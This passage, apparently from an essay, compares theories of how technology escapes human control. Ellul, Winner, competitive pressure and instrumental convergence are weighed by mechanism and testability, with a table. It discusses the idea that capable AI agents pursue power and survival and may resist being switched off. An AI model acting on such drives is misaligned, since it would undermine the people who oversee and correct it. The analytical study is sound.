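Winner's conditions are better than Ellul's because he expects people to adapt most to large systems they can't do without. But he has no clear way to distinguish this adaptation from ordinary learning, so it is hard to say what would count as evidence against his account.

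Instrumental convergence has a precise mechanism and, since Tarsney's work on absolute power, a fairly precise condition. It is harder to test because Omohundro made an exception for systems whose designers had counteracted the drives. If a capable agent lets people switch it off, the argument may be wrong, or the agent's designers may have counteracted those drives.

| Account | Names a mechanism | Predicts when the effect is strong or weak | Some observation would count against it |
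|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul | Yes: techniques create problems and openings for more techniques | Hardly: he expects it everywhere | Only if automatism is a trend |
| Winner | Yes: people adapt their aims to the systems they depend on | Partly: strongest in large systems people can't do without | Partly: the aims stay the same, but this is hard to measure |
| Competitive pressure | Yes: those who hold back lose to those who don't | Yes: strongest when rivals are close and can't check on each other | Yes: developers without rivals take just as many risks |
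| Instrumental convergence | Yes: power and survival help with most goals | Partly: clearest when an agent is near absolute power | Partly: capable agents accept shutdown without special training |
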